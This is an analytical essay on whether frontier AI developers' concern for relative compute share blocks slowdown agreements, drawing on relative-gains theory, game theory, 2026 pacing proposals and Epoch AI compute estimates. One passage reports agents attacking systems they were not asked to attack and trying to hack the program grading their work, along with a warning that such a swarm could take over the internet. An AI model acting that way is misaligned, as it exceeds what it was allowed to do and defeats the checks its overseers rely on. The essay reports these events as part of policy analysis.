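# Relative compute share and cooperation among frontier AI developers

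## Relative gains and the proposals to slow frontier AI

In international relations theory, a party's relative gain from an agreement is what it gets minus what its rival gets. Its absolute gain is what it gets compared with having no agreement. Since the late 1970s, scholars have disputed whether states refuse agreements that would benefit them because a rival would benefit more.

In 2026 the same question became practical for companies. Frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. They compete for compute, the computing capacity used to develop and run AI models, and appear to want a larger share of it. In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of such companies asked for the means to slow AI development deliberately, and in September several of the companies' leaders said that it ought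 to slow. A slowdown agreement would limit how fast AI capabilities advance. Each developer would sign it with its competitors, and some might gain more than others.

### A deal that benefits both sides unequally

Suppose developers A and B could share a facility for testing their models. Sharing would save A $30 million and B $50 million. A's absolute gain would be $30 million, but its relative gain would be $30 million minus $50 million, or -$20 million. B's relative gain would be $20 million.

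A signs if it cares only about absolute gains and refuses if it cares only about relative gains. In the second case, it would even prefer a scheme that cost it $5 million, as long as the scheme cost B $30 million. Relative gains between two parties always add up to zero, so two developers that cared only about relative gains could never find a deal that both preferred to no deal. At best, a deal would affect both equally and leave them indifferent.

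Hardly anyone in the dispute thinks that real states are as single-minded as that. The argument is about the cases in between, and a single number, the relative-gains weight r, can describe where a party falls. It is 0 for a party that is indifferent to its rival's gain and 1 for a party that minds its rival's gain as much as it values its own. We can calculate the r at which a given deal fails, but it is harder to explain why r would ever rise above 0, and international relations theorists have given competing answers.

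### Anarchy and the fear of a partner's gain

Most of those answers start from anarchy, which in this literature means that no authority stands above the parties. In *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, Oye (1985) argues that states cannot guarantee they will keep their promises, because they cannot hand ultimate control over their conduct to a higher power. Oye also notes that anarchy has produced arms races and arms control, trade wars and tariff truces. Anarchy alone therefore does not determine whether a particular deal will succeed.

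Kenneth Waltz argued in *Theory of International Politics* (1979), which gave modern realism its standard form, that anarchy makes states judge deals by relative gains. A secure state can ask whether both sides will gain, but an insecure one has to ask "Who will gain more?" because its partner might use the larger gain to damage or destroy it. This difficulty remains even when both would benefit greatly, so long as each fears what the other will do with its new strength. Waltz's reason for concern about relative gains is security rather than envy, so it would not apply if the partner could never turn its gain into a threat.

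Liberal institutionalists such as Robert Keohane accepted that states live under anarchy but argued that they could still cooperate. They saw cheating as the main obstacle, and international institutions as a way to expose it and make promises more credible. Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, replied that they had misconstrued what realists mean by anarchy. Institutionalists took it to mean only that nobody enforces promises, while realists also take it to mean that nobody protects a state from a stronger one. On Grieco's account, a state considering a deal therefore fears both that its partner will cheat and that its partner will comply but gain more than it does.

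The shared testing facility shows why the fear of cheating should be kept separate from the concern about relative gains. If a perfect inspector guaranteed that B paid its full part of the costs, A would no longer have to fear cheating, but B would still end up $20 million better off than A. A more equal split of the savings would narrow that gap but would not prevent cheating. Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, a reply to Grieco, supposed that Grieco's article must be among the most cited in the field in recent years.

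Grieco saw states as defensive. In his account, they want to stop others from pulling ahead rather than open the widest possible lead themselves, and they mind a partner's gains more when the partner is an old adversary than when it is an old ally. The distinction is important for AI companies because a developer that only wants to avoid falling behind can accept terms that preserve the present ranking, but those terms work against a developer that wants to overtake a rival.

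### The institutionalist reply

In *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory*, Keohane and Martin (1995) objected to treating relative gains as always decisive, though they did not deny that relative gains can matter. They were responding to the realist John Mearsheimer, who had written that states "must be motivated primarily by relative gains concerns" when they consider cooperation. They pointed out that Mearsheimer conceded later in the same article that this might be false where the threat of aggressive war is low, for instance where each side has nuclear forces that could survive a first strike and retaliate.

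Keohane and Martin concluded that the importance of relative gains depends on conditions such as the number of major actors and whether military technology favours attack or defence. They also relied on work by Duncan Snidal, who had shown in 1991 that concern about relative gains is unlikely to have much effect on cooperation when the absolute gains are substantial or when more than two states are involved. They conceded to the realists that institutions will not be significant when there are only two states and their interests conflict perfectly.

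Keohane and Martin also argue that institutions can help when the division of gains is the problem. There is usually more than one way to cooperate, and each favours somebody, so states that all want a deal may still fail to agree on which one. An institution can make one version stand out as the obvious choice. It can also provide information about who is gaining how much, for example by disclosing the military spending of alliance members, so that the parties can even out the gains over time. Keohane and Martin thus answer Grieco's second fear as institutionalists had answered the first, with information.

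Information helps a state that has overestimated its partner's gain, but not one that has estimated the gain correctly and finds it dangerous. In that case, someone has to change the terms. The two camps are closer than the tone of their exchanges suggests, since both hold that concern about relative gains grows with the danger that a partner will use its advantage to do harm.

Frontier AI meets some of the institutionalists' conditions and some of the realists'. There are more than two leading developers, and avoiding a catastrophe would be a very large absolute gain for all of them. Both points favour the institutionalists. The realists' case is stronger if a modest lead in AI can grow into a commanding one, because a rival's small gain today could then be decisive later.

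### Two games

Game theorists use two simple models for parties that would like to cooperate but do not trust each other. In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by defecting, whatever the other does, even though both prefer joint cooperation to joint defection. In an assurance game, each party prefers to cooperate if it is confident that the other will. The table shows developer A's payoffs when A and B each choose between slowing down and racing. The numbers are illustrative, higher numbers are better for A, and B's payoffs mirror A's.

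| What the developers do | A's payoff in a prisoner's dilemma | A's payoff in an assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 3 | 4 |
| A races, B slows down | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 1 | 1 |
| A slows down, B races | 0 | 0 |

The games differ only in the top two rows. In the prisoner's dilemma, A most prefers to race while B slows down. If B slows down, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing down; if B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing down. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both race and get 1, when they could have had 3 each by slowing down. A promise to slow down doesn't change this unless something also changes the payoffs, such as a penalty for racing or the prospect that B will race too if A breaks the promise.

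In the assurance game, A's favourite outcome is that both developers slow down, and only doubt about B would lead it to race. With these payoffs, A does better by slowing down if it thinks B is more likely than not to do the same, and by racing if it thinks B is less likely than not to. Two developers that both want a slowdown can therefore end up racing because each suspects that the other has different preferences. To avoid this, each needs evidence that the other wants a slowdown too.

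Jervis (1978) used the prisoner's dilemma to explain why cooperation becomes more likely as each side stands to lose less from being exploited and gain less from exploiting the other, as mutual cooperation brings larger gains and mutual defection larger losses, and as each side comes to expect the other to cooperate. Jervis added that rivalry eases when defence has the advantage over attack and when each side can tell the other's defensive preparations from offensive ones.

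Developers' concern about relative gains can change which game they are in. In the assurance game, if A races while B slows, A gets one point less than if both slow, but B drops from 4 to 0. If A minds B's gains enough, it will prefer this outcome, and the assurance game becomes a prisoner's dilemma even though the technology and the danger are the same. So predicting whether developers will cooperate requires knowing how they feel about each other's success, as well as whether they all fear a catastrophe.

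### What developers proposed in 2026

As late as January 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thought a slowdown was fundamentally impossible. Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)*, recalls his reasoning that if democracies slowed down, autocracies would continue without restraint. The bottom row of the table describes the same situation for companies instead of countries.

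In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), and "pacing" has since become the supporters' usual word for a slowdown. The signatories wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing. These tools would provide the option to slow down, but the signatories did not call on anyone to use it yet. Their request bound no company, although Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it.

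The employees attributed the lack of a slowdown to "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". That explanation fits both the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game, because slowing down alone is the worst outcome in each. The comment by John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, fits the assurance game somewhat better. Schulman signed because the statement helps to establish common knowledge that coordination may be necessary, and he hoped that the companies would start designing mechanisms before the government became involved. Common knowledge helps parties who would cooperate if they were sure of each other much more than it helps parties in a prisoner's dilemma.

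On 12 September Amodei published an essay that reversed the January position. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems had become able to help build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The other reason was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded their work. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet. An extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, if developers spent it on safety research, could in Amodei's view greatly reduce the risk. The essay sets out three steps:

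1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, so that they can check whether the company keeps its safety commitments.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Frontier developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult and would need government support.
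3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed only to the embedded evaluators, which it promised at once, whatever its competitors did. The other two steps were proposals for others to join. Puel observes that no AI laboratory had committed to unilateral measures of this sort before, and that the measures were modest. Letting inspectors in gives up some secrecy but does not by itself slow a company down.

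Amodei makes many claims about relative position in arguing for a slowdown. Amodei writes that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage or the American lead in AI. The size of that lead also limits how much they can slow down. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, quotes Amodei's warning that if the democracies slow down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects "will pull ahead". This reasoning resembles Waltz's, since Amodei supports a slowdown only up to the point where a rival gains too much from it.

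ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Amodei ranked possible agreements with China by difficulty. He considered a ban on narrow and plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, the most feasible. Testing models before release would be harder to agree on, and a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement harder still. Amodei argued that going from extremely fast to somewhat fast would sacrifice little strategic advantage, and compared the speed limit with Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers and left each country its deterrent. A country with fewer missiles than its rival could tolerate the gap because it could still retaliate. The comparison assumes that a developer or country behind in AI would keep something similar, which is an open question.

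The endorsements came within nine hours, in the following order according to Berkowitz. Elon Musk, who heads xAI (by then renamed SpaceXAI) and had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote, "Dario is right." Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." Demis Hassabis, who co-founded and chairs Google DeepMind, said that the direction was correct and that the details needed working through. Altman went furthest. According to ABC News, he said that OpenAI would follow Anthropic in admitting embedded evaluators, and that it did not have to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. Musk and Hassabis expressed approval in their quoted remarks but did not commit to anything.

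David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, responded by daring OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily, without waiting for the government. If they did not, he said, people would know that the talk of pacing was a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that suit the companies they are supposed to restrain. But a refusal would be weak evidence of insincerity, because a developer that wants a joint slowdown, and would keep to one, still has good reason not to slow down alone. It would be more informative to know what the developer would do if it were certain that the others had slowed down.

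Unlike states, American companies have a government above them, which ought to make cooperation easier. That government chose a light-touch approach on 29 September, when President Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the accord's four layers of control. Companies are to monitor their models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, have an independent outsider assess it too, and put an independent board committee in charge of overseeing the other three layers. They also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

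These promises cover more companies than any others made that autumn, but they are voluntary, and none of the four layers limits how fast a signatory may advance. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though its text allows that laws might eventually follow. Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei described it to journalists as only "a start", while Sacks praised the companies for accepting responsibility. No Chinese developer signed, so all of them are outsiders, meaning developers that could compete but are not bound by the agreement.

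In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) followed Amodei's earlier appeal with an outline for legislation based on five principles. Developers would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also set a speed limit to keep recursive self-improvement from becoming complete, and provide for pacing the frontier as a whole. By then Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators and had taken other voluntary actions, which Amodei calls first steps towards following the framework and hopes to formalise over time. Amodei still rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly to keep authoritarian states from building powerful AI first. The essay also calls for coordinating with China while "holding the line on export controls", the American restrictions on selling advanced chips abroad,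 so the United States would seek an agreement with China while continuing to limit its compute.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the American advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions and that a federal law should set a minimum which states may exceed. Mowshowitz is less persuaded by Amodei's "Race to the Top" strategy, in which a company adopts responsible practices and competitive pressure leads others to copy them. Amodei writes that this works better for the leading company, but admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. He also says that Anthropic has at times given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that it sometimes does this, but says that at other times it does not. Either way, the strategy gives even a public-spirited developer a reason to care about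 its rank.

Companies have so far made their firmest promises on the least contentious matters. In September they committed to inspection, internal controls and meetings. None of those commitments set a rate of progress or a ceiling on compute, the kinds of terms on which relative gains would matter most. If one developer has 60 units of compute and another has 40, a freeze keeps the first ahead. A common ceiling of 50 units also slows development, but it removes the first developer's lead and lets the second one grow. Both developers might be safer under either rule than under none, but each could still reject the rule that favours the other. Which slowdown agreements can developers accept if they want a larger share of compute?

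## Measuring compute share and judging whether a developer seeks it

A developer's compute share is its compute divided by a stated total, which can be the world's compute or that of the leading developers. How compute share affects cooperation depends on which total is used and on whether developers want a larger share. Most developers keep their figures secret, so anyone calculating a share has to estimate both the developer's compute and the total. The most detailed public estimates come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI.

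### Counting chips and deciding whose they are

Developers use chips of very different speeds, made by Nvidia, Google, Amazon and others. To add them up, researchers convert them into H100-equivalents, with one Nvidia H100 chip counting as one. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) takes the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second, according to its specifications, and divides it by the H100's 1,979 trillion. Amazon's Trainium2 is rated at 1,299 trillion, so it counts as about two thirds of an H100. Nvidia's newer GB200 counts as about two and a half.

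H100-equivalents measure rated arithmetic performance, but the services developers sell depend on more than arithmetic. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while capacity measured in 8-bit operations grew only 2.6-fold. Two developers with the same number of H100-equivalents may therefore be able to serve quite different numbers of customers.

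Chip ownership is a poor guide to which developer is ahead in compute. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud providers such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, a quarter of the world's total, but it rents many of them to other companies and needs others for products such as search and advertising. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) therefore counts the compute that each developer uses to do research, train models and run them for customers (inference).

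Negotiators of a slowdown agreement would also have to choose between limiting the chips a company owns and limiting the chips it uses. A limit on ownership would restrict Google and Meta but leave OpenAI and Anthropic free to rent more. A limit on use would apply equally to all four, but inspectors would have to know how Google uses its chips as well as how many it has.

The table gives Epoch AI's estimates of use in December 2025, in millions of H100-equivalents, and the shares that follow from the medians.

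| Developer | Median | 90% interval | Share of the five | Share of 16 million worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.743 | 1.251–2.185 | 28% | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.583 | 1.008–2.549 | 26% | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.190 | 0.842–1.717 | 19% | 7% |
| Meta | 0.996 | 0.606–1.638 | 16% | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.615 | 0.551–0.700 | 10% | 4% |
| All five | 6.127 | | 100% | 38% |

Some of these figures are much more reliable than others. OpenAI disclosed that it had 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI calculated how many Nvidia chips of each generation that capacity could power. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending gave 1.64 million H100-equivalents, close to the first result.

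Epoch AI had to start its estimate for Anthropic from 1.4 gigawatts, a figure OpenAI gave its investors while arguing that Anthropic was behind. Anthropic's reported spending on cloud compute in 2025 was 42 per cent of OpenAI's, which suggests a wider gap than the power figures do. But one Amazon campus in Indiana held about 470,000 H100-equivalents, apparently all or mostly for Anthropic, so a total above a million for Anthropic is plausible.

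DeepMind's figure involves the most guesswork. Epoch AI took the chips Google owned, assumed that 69 per cent were running, and assigned 46 per cent of the running chips to DeepMind, though that last percentage could be anywhere from 32 to 67. If the medians for the other four developers are right, DeepMind's share of the five developers' combined compute could lie between 18 and 36 per cent. A similar calculation for OpenAI gives 22 to 33 per cent. An agreement to keep each share within a few points of its starting level could not rely on outside estimates this uncertain, so the parties would have to disclose their internal records.

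The world total is uncertain too. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that 16 million of these were operating, assuming that a chip takes three months to go into service. If it takes six months, about 12 million were operating, and the five developers used roughly half of the world's compute instead of 38 per cent.

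### The choice of total

The five developers' shares of their combined compute add up to 100 per cent, so one developer can gain only what the others lose. All five can increase their shares of the world's AI compute at once, because much of that compute does other work, such as recommending videos or running smaller developers' models. In an example from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20 per cent of the world's compute between them. If they quadruple their compute every year while the world's triples, they will have 40 per cent after two and a half years and about 80 per cent within five.

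During those years, neither would have to take anything from the other. Developers that want a larger share of the world's compute can all get it for a while. But they cannot all move up among the five, so if that is their aim, a slowdown agreement has to settle who gives way. The difference would fade as the leading developers acquired the compute that others now have.

By late November 2026, Epoch AI had published no later comparison of all five. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* was last updated on 9 September, but its estimates still end in December 2025. The market can change a lot in a year. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, a developer must more than triple its compute every year to keep its share. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped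 about 2 million H100-equivalents of the chips it makes for Google, more than OpenAI's entire capacity at the end of 2025.

Spending figures give a rough idea of whose compute share has changed. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) found that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in that quarter, and that OpenAI's spending was growing threefold a year. Anthropic has therefore probably gained on OpenAI since December, though spending does not correspond exactly to the number of chips. Anthropic uses many Google and Amazon chips, which may cost it less than Nvidia's.

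### How share relates to capability

The developer with the most compute does not necessarily have the best models or the most customers. Anthropic used about two thirds as much compute as OpenAI at the end of 2025. But *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts Anthropic's annualised revenue at $65 billion by the end of July 2026, compared with just over $40 billion for OpenAI in August.

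One reason is that methods improve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to algorithmic progress, meaning techniques that get more out of the same compute. Kaplan also disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. That leaves room for exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, that Anthropic's largest models may well have used more.

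Reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards, can also widen the gap between scale and ability. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports, using Kaplan's data, that three successive Claude Sonnet models were nearly equal at predicting text after the first stage of training. But they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capabilities index.

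Compute share still matters, because the training run that produces a finished model is a small part of what a large developer does with its chips in a year. A million H100-equivalents running at a third of their rated speed could perform 10²⁶ operations in less than two days. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other research rather than final runs. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on the disclosure, says that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish expects AI systems that do research on algorithms to speed up progress even if training runs do not grow much, but still regards compute as an important foundation for AI research.

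Better algorithms themselves come partly from compute, because researchers need it to find out which of their ideas work. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the rate of software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

If a developer doubles its research compute and changes nothing else, its software progress speeds up by 37 per cent. METR, which evaluates AI models, attributed 80 per cent of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI. Tadepalli argues that the share falls below 50 per cent once one accounts for the extra compute Anthropic would have bought to test its researchers' additional ideas.

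The formula gives OpenAI only a modest advantage when applied to the December medians. OpenAI had 46 per cent more compute than Anthropic, which would have made its software progress about 19 per cent faster if the two had equal labour and devoted the same fraction of their compute to research. The fractions probably differed. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and inference in 2025, while Anthropic spent more than half of its compute budget on research and training. If Anthropic's fraction was 60 per cent, OpenAI had only 22 per cent more research compute. A developer worried about a rival's progress should therefore watch the rival's research compute more closely than its total.

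### Telling a wish for share from customer demand

A developer may buy compute as fast as it can to outrank its rivals, or only to serve waiting customers. Customer demand explains much of the buying in 2026. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put the growth in demand for tokens, the small units of text that models process, at about tenfold a year and the growth in supply at three- to fourfold. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that the largest cloud companies would invest nearly $700 billion during the year and that the industry was still not buying enough compute to meet demand.

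Customer demand is enough to explain the scale of compute purchases by the two developers with the best data. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose about sevenfold in the first seven months of 2026, while its compute spending was growing fourfold a year. OpenAI's revenue and compute spending were both growing about threefold. This does not rule out that they also wanted a larger share of compute, since a developer with both motives would have bought at least as much.

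To tell the motives apart, we need situations where they lead to different choices. Suppose a rival signs a contract for a large new data centre, while the developer's customers and the price of chips stay the same. A developer that only wants to serve its customers would keep to its plans, but one that cares about its share of compute would order more. Such cases are hard to observe in practice because a rival's purchase usually affects chip prices and may draw customers away.

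A developer's use of spare capacity is a cleaner test of whether it seeks compute share. If it cares only about profit, it should rent chips it cannot use profitably to whoever pays most, even a competitor. If it also wants share, it may leave the chips idle or charge a competitor more than it would charge a company that builds no frontier models. The size of that surcharge would roughly indicate how much it minds the competitor's gain.

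It would also help to know how developers use their chips. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that developers log their workloads and publish how they divide their compute. One of their two example disclosures, with no slowdown in force, shows 66 per cent of compute going to research on new capabilities. The other, under a slowdown, shows 20 per cent going to capabilities research and 51 per cent to serving customers. A developer could move from the first division to the second without losing compute share. This change would be much easier to accept for a developer that mainly wanted to serve its present customers than for one that wanted to stay ahead in capabilities.

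The most direct test of whether a developer seeks compute share would be which of two rules it chose. Suppose a developer has 30 units of compute and its only rival has 20. The first rule would let the developer grow to 60 units and the rival to 50, giving the developer 55 per cent of the total. The second would let the developer grow to 50 and hold the rival at 20, giving the developer 71 per cent. A developer that chose the second rule would be giving up compute for a larger share. No developer has publicly faced such a choice, but negotiations over a slowdown would present many of them, and the rules each company accepted would be better evidence of its aims than its past purchases.

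### What developers have said and done

In April 2026, OpenAI openly cited its compute lead in a memo to investors with the subject line "Compute is the ballgame" (Kim, *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*). OpenAI compared its 1.9 gigawatts with Anthropic's 1.4 and forecast that Anthropic would have 7 to 8 gigawatts by the end of 2027. OpenAI itself planned to reach 30 gigawatts by 2030 and wrote that "our ramp is materially ahead and widening".

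OpenAI was describing a growing gap between its capacity and Anthropic's, which is not quite the same as a growing share. Quartz reports that OpenAI expected its own capacity to reach the low double digits of gigawatts. If that means 12 gigawatts at the end of 2027, its lead over Anthropic would grow from half a gigawatt to 4 or 5, but its share of their combined capacity would rise only from 58 per cent to between 60 and 63.

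OpenAI also had a financial reason to make the comparison, apart from any desire to win, because it had to defend its heavy spending on compute to people who might soon be able to buy shares in either company. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tells Investors It Has Computing Advantage Over Anthropic* (2026) reports that OpenAI sent the memo after Anthropic had announced a more powerful model, Mythos, and while Anthropic was considering a public offering. A week earlier, Axios had reported that OpenAI's spending was reducing demand for its shares. OpenAI told investors that the gap mattered because "compute is now a product constraint", which is an argument about customers. The memo is good evidence that OpenAI thought a lead would impress investors, but weak evidence that it would give up profit to keep one.

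Musk's stated aim comes closer to wanting a large share of compute for its own sake. In December 2025 he wrote that xAI would have "more AI compute than everyone else combined" in less than five years, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says xAI will have more AI compute than everyone else*. The outlet doubted that even Musk could outbuild the rest of the industry. At the time, xAI had about 4 per cent of the world's operating compute. To overtake everyone else in five years, it would need an annual growth factor nearly twice theirs, which means growing more than sixfold a year if they kept growing at the recent rate.

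Musk has also set a target of 50 million H100-equivalents in five years, which does not fit the larger claim, because at the recent growth rate the whole world would have about that many by the end of 2026. Musk was replying to a post that called xAI the best team to join, so he may have aimed the remark at recruits as much as at rivals.

But his company's next large decision put money above compute share. In 2026 it agreed to rent Anthropic all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of the neighbouring Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. It has also rented capacity to Google. On the December figures, renting out Colossus 1 alone would cut SpaceXAI's share of the five developers' compute from 10 per cent to 5 and raise Anthropic's from 19 to 24.

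However, the rental does not show that SpaceXAI is indifferent to Anthropic's success. Epoch AI thinks Anthropic may be paying well above the usual price. If SpaceXAI gains more from the deal than Anthropic does, it could sign even if it minded Anthropic's gain as much as it valued its own. SpaceXAI also still owns the chips, and planned to expand Colossus 2 to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents. It may have given up share for a few years to pay for a larger share later.

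Google also supplies Anthropic and owns part of it, although Google DeepMind competes with Anthropic directly. Under an agreement announced in April 2026, Google and Broadcom are to provide Anthropic with about 3.5 gigawatts of capacity from 2027, two and a half times what OpenAI had attributed to Anthropic for the end of 2025. Google receives payments from Anthropic and, as a shareholder, benefits when Anthropic does well. Cross-ownership is therefore a possible way to reduce rivalry.

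All this is strong evidence that Google as a whole does not put compute share first. It is weaker evidence about DeepMind, whose researchers could have used some of those chips. DeepMind's leaders might mind Anthropic's progress much more than the leaders of Google's cloud business do. Google's position in negotiating a slowdown could depend on which group it listened to.

In *When AI builds itself*, an essay from the first half of 2026, Anthropic wrote that if the means of verification existed, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, takes this to mean that a market leader is prepared to halt its most lucrative work if its competitors do the same. Anthropic's wording is more cautious than that. The company was predicting its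 own behaviour under conditions that did not yet hold, and it gave up little by making that prediction.

We would expect a developer in an assurance game to make this statement. But a developer that was ahead and wanted to stay there could also have written it, because a joint pause preserves the ranking. In the same essay, Anthropic warned that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up. This is a concern about rank for the sake of security, which was Waltz's reason, rather than for its own sake. Knowing whether Anthropic would accept a slowdown that let Meta or SpaceXAI catch up with it would be more revealing.

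Anthropic's purchases are somewhat better evidence. In February 2026 Amodei said the company was spending "somewhat less than some of the other players" on compute and suggested that some competitors did not understand the risks they were taking. A developer determined to increase its share would probably not have held back while chips were for sale. Demand then outgrew Anthropic's capacity, and OpenAI told its investors the caution had been a miscalculation. When Anthropic signed larger contracts in April, its finance chief, Krishna Rao, said it needed them to keep up with its growth.

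Since June, Anthropic has also proposed that regulation should cover large developers' models starting at 10²⁵ training operations instead of 10²⁶. McCandlish thinks this would affect Anthropic more than most competitors because he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently. A company very worried about its relative position would not volunteer for the heavier burden, though this burden is light.

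None of these developers behaves as though gaining compute share mattered more than everything else. All of them, especially SpaceXAI and OpenAI, plausibly have some concern about rivals' gains, but there is too little evidence to quantify it.

### Why a profit-seeking firm might chase share

Even if a developer's owners want only profit, the people it depends on, such as investors, may compare it with its rivals. Investors can choose between OpenAI and Anthropic, and if they expect only a few companies to survive, they will prefer whichever seems likely to lead. They do not always reward the biggest spender, as OpenAI's experience in the spring of 2026 shows.

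Researchers also compare employers' compute, because having more lets them test more of their ideas. When Mark Zuckerberg was recruiting for Meta's new AI laboratory in 2025, he promised "by far the greatest compute per researcher". This promise was about Meta's rank on that measure rather than its share of total compute, since a laboratory with little compute could keep it by employing few researchers.

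A subtler reason comes from economics. In *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, Fershtman and Judd (1987) showed that owners who want only profit may earn more by telling their managers to pursue something else as well, a practice economists call strategic delegation. In their model, owners reward managers partly for sales. When firms compete by choosing how much to produce, a manager paid this way produces more than a profit-maximiser would. A rival that knows about the contract then cuts its own production, because otherwise the price would fall too far.

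A reward for beating the rival has the same effect. Suppose two developers sell the same service. Each unit costs $10 to supply, and the price is $100 minus $1 for every unit they sell in total. Each developer's owner can tell its manager to maximise either profit or profit minus a third of the rival's profit. The second instruction gives the manager a relative-gains weight r of one third.

| Instructions to managers | A sells | B sells | A's profit | B's profit |
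|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both maximise profit | 30 | 30 | $900 | $900 |
| A's manager also minds B's profit | 36 | 27 | $972 | $729 |
| Both mind the other's profit | 33.75 | 33.75 | $759 | $759 |

If B's manager maximises profit, A's owners earn $972 with a competitive manager and $900 with a profit-maximising one. If B's manager is competitive, they earn $759 with a competitive manager and $729 with a profit-maximising one. A's owners therefore prefer a competitive manager in both cases, as do B's, so each company earns $141 less than if both managers maximised profit. The owners are in a prisoner's dilemma, and their companies act as if they cared about relative gains, although none of the owners do.

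Developers commit to capacity years in advance and can hardly hide a gigawatt data centre, which fits the model. But the advantage in the model comes from making the rival cut back, and a developer that can sell all the compute it gets has no reason to cut back. Fershtman and Judd also found that the result reverses when firms selling differentiated products compete on price, because owners then want their managers to be less aggressive.

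In laboratory and business studies, people have sometimes given up profit to beat a rival. Even without a special contract, a founder who is known to hate losing may have the same effect on competitors as a manager paid to win.

The reason a developer cares about relative compute share affects what it would accept in a slowdown agreement. If owners encourage rivalry only because the other side does, both sides would welcome a binding deal that let them stop, and each would gain $141 in the example. A founder who enjoys being first would still want compensation for giving up the lead. Both kinds of developer may make the same opening demands, so a negotiator cannot assume that a developer's resistance will disappear once its rivals have signed.

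## Calculating when relative concern blocks a two-party deal

Nobody yet knows how much one AI developer minds another's gains. But for any two-party deal, we can calculate how much a party would have to mind its rival's gain before it refused or broke the deal. Negotiators need better terms if even a mildly jealous party would do so, but can leave the terms alone if only an extremely jealous one would.

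### From Grieco's formula to a single weight

Joseph Grieco's 1988 article put the realist view of what states want into a formula, which Lieshout later examined in detail:

U = V − k(W − V)

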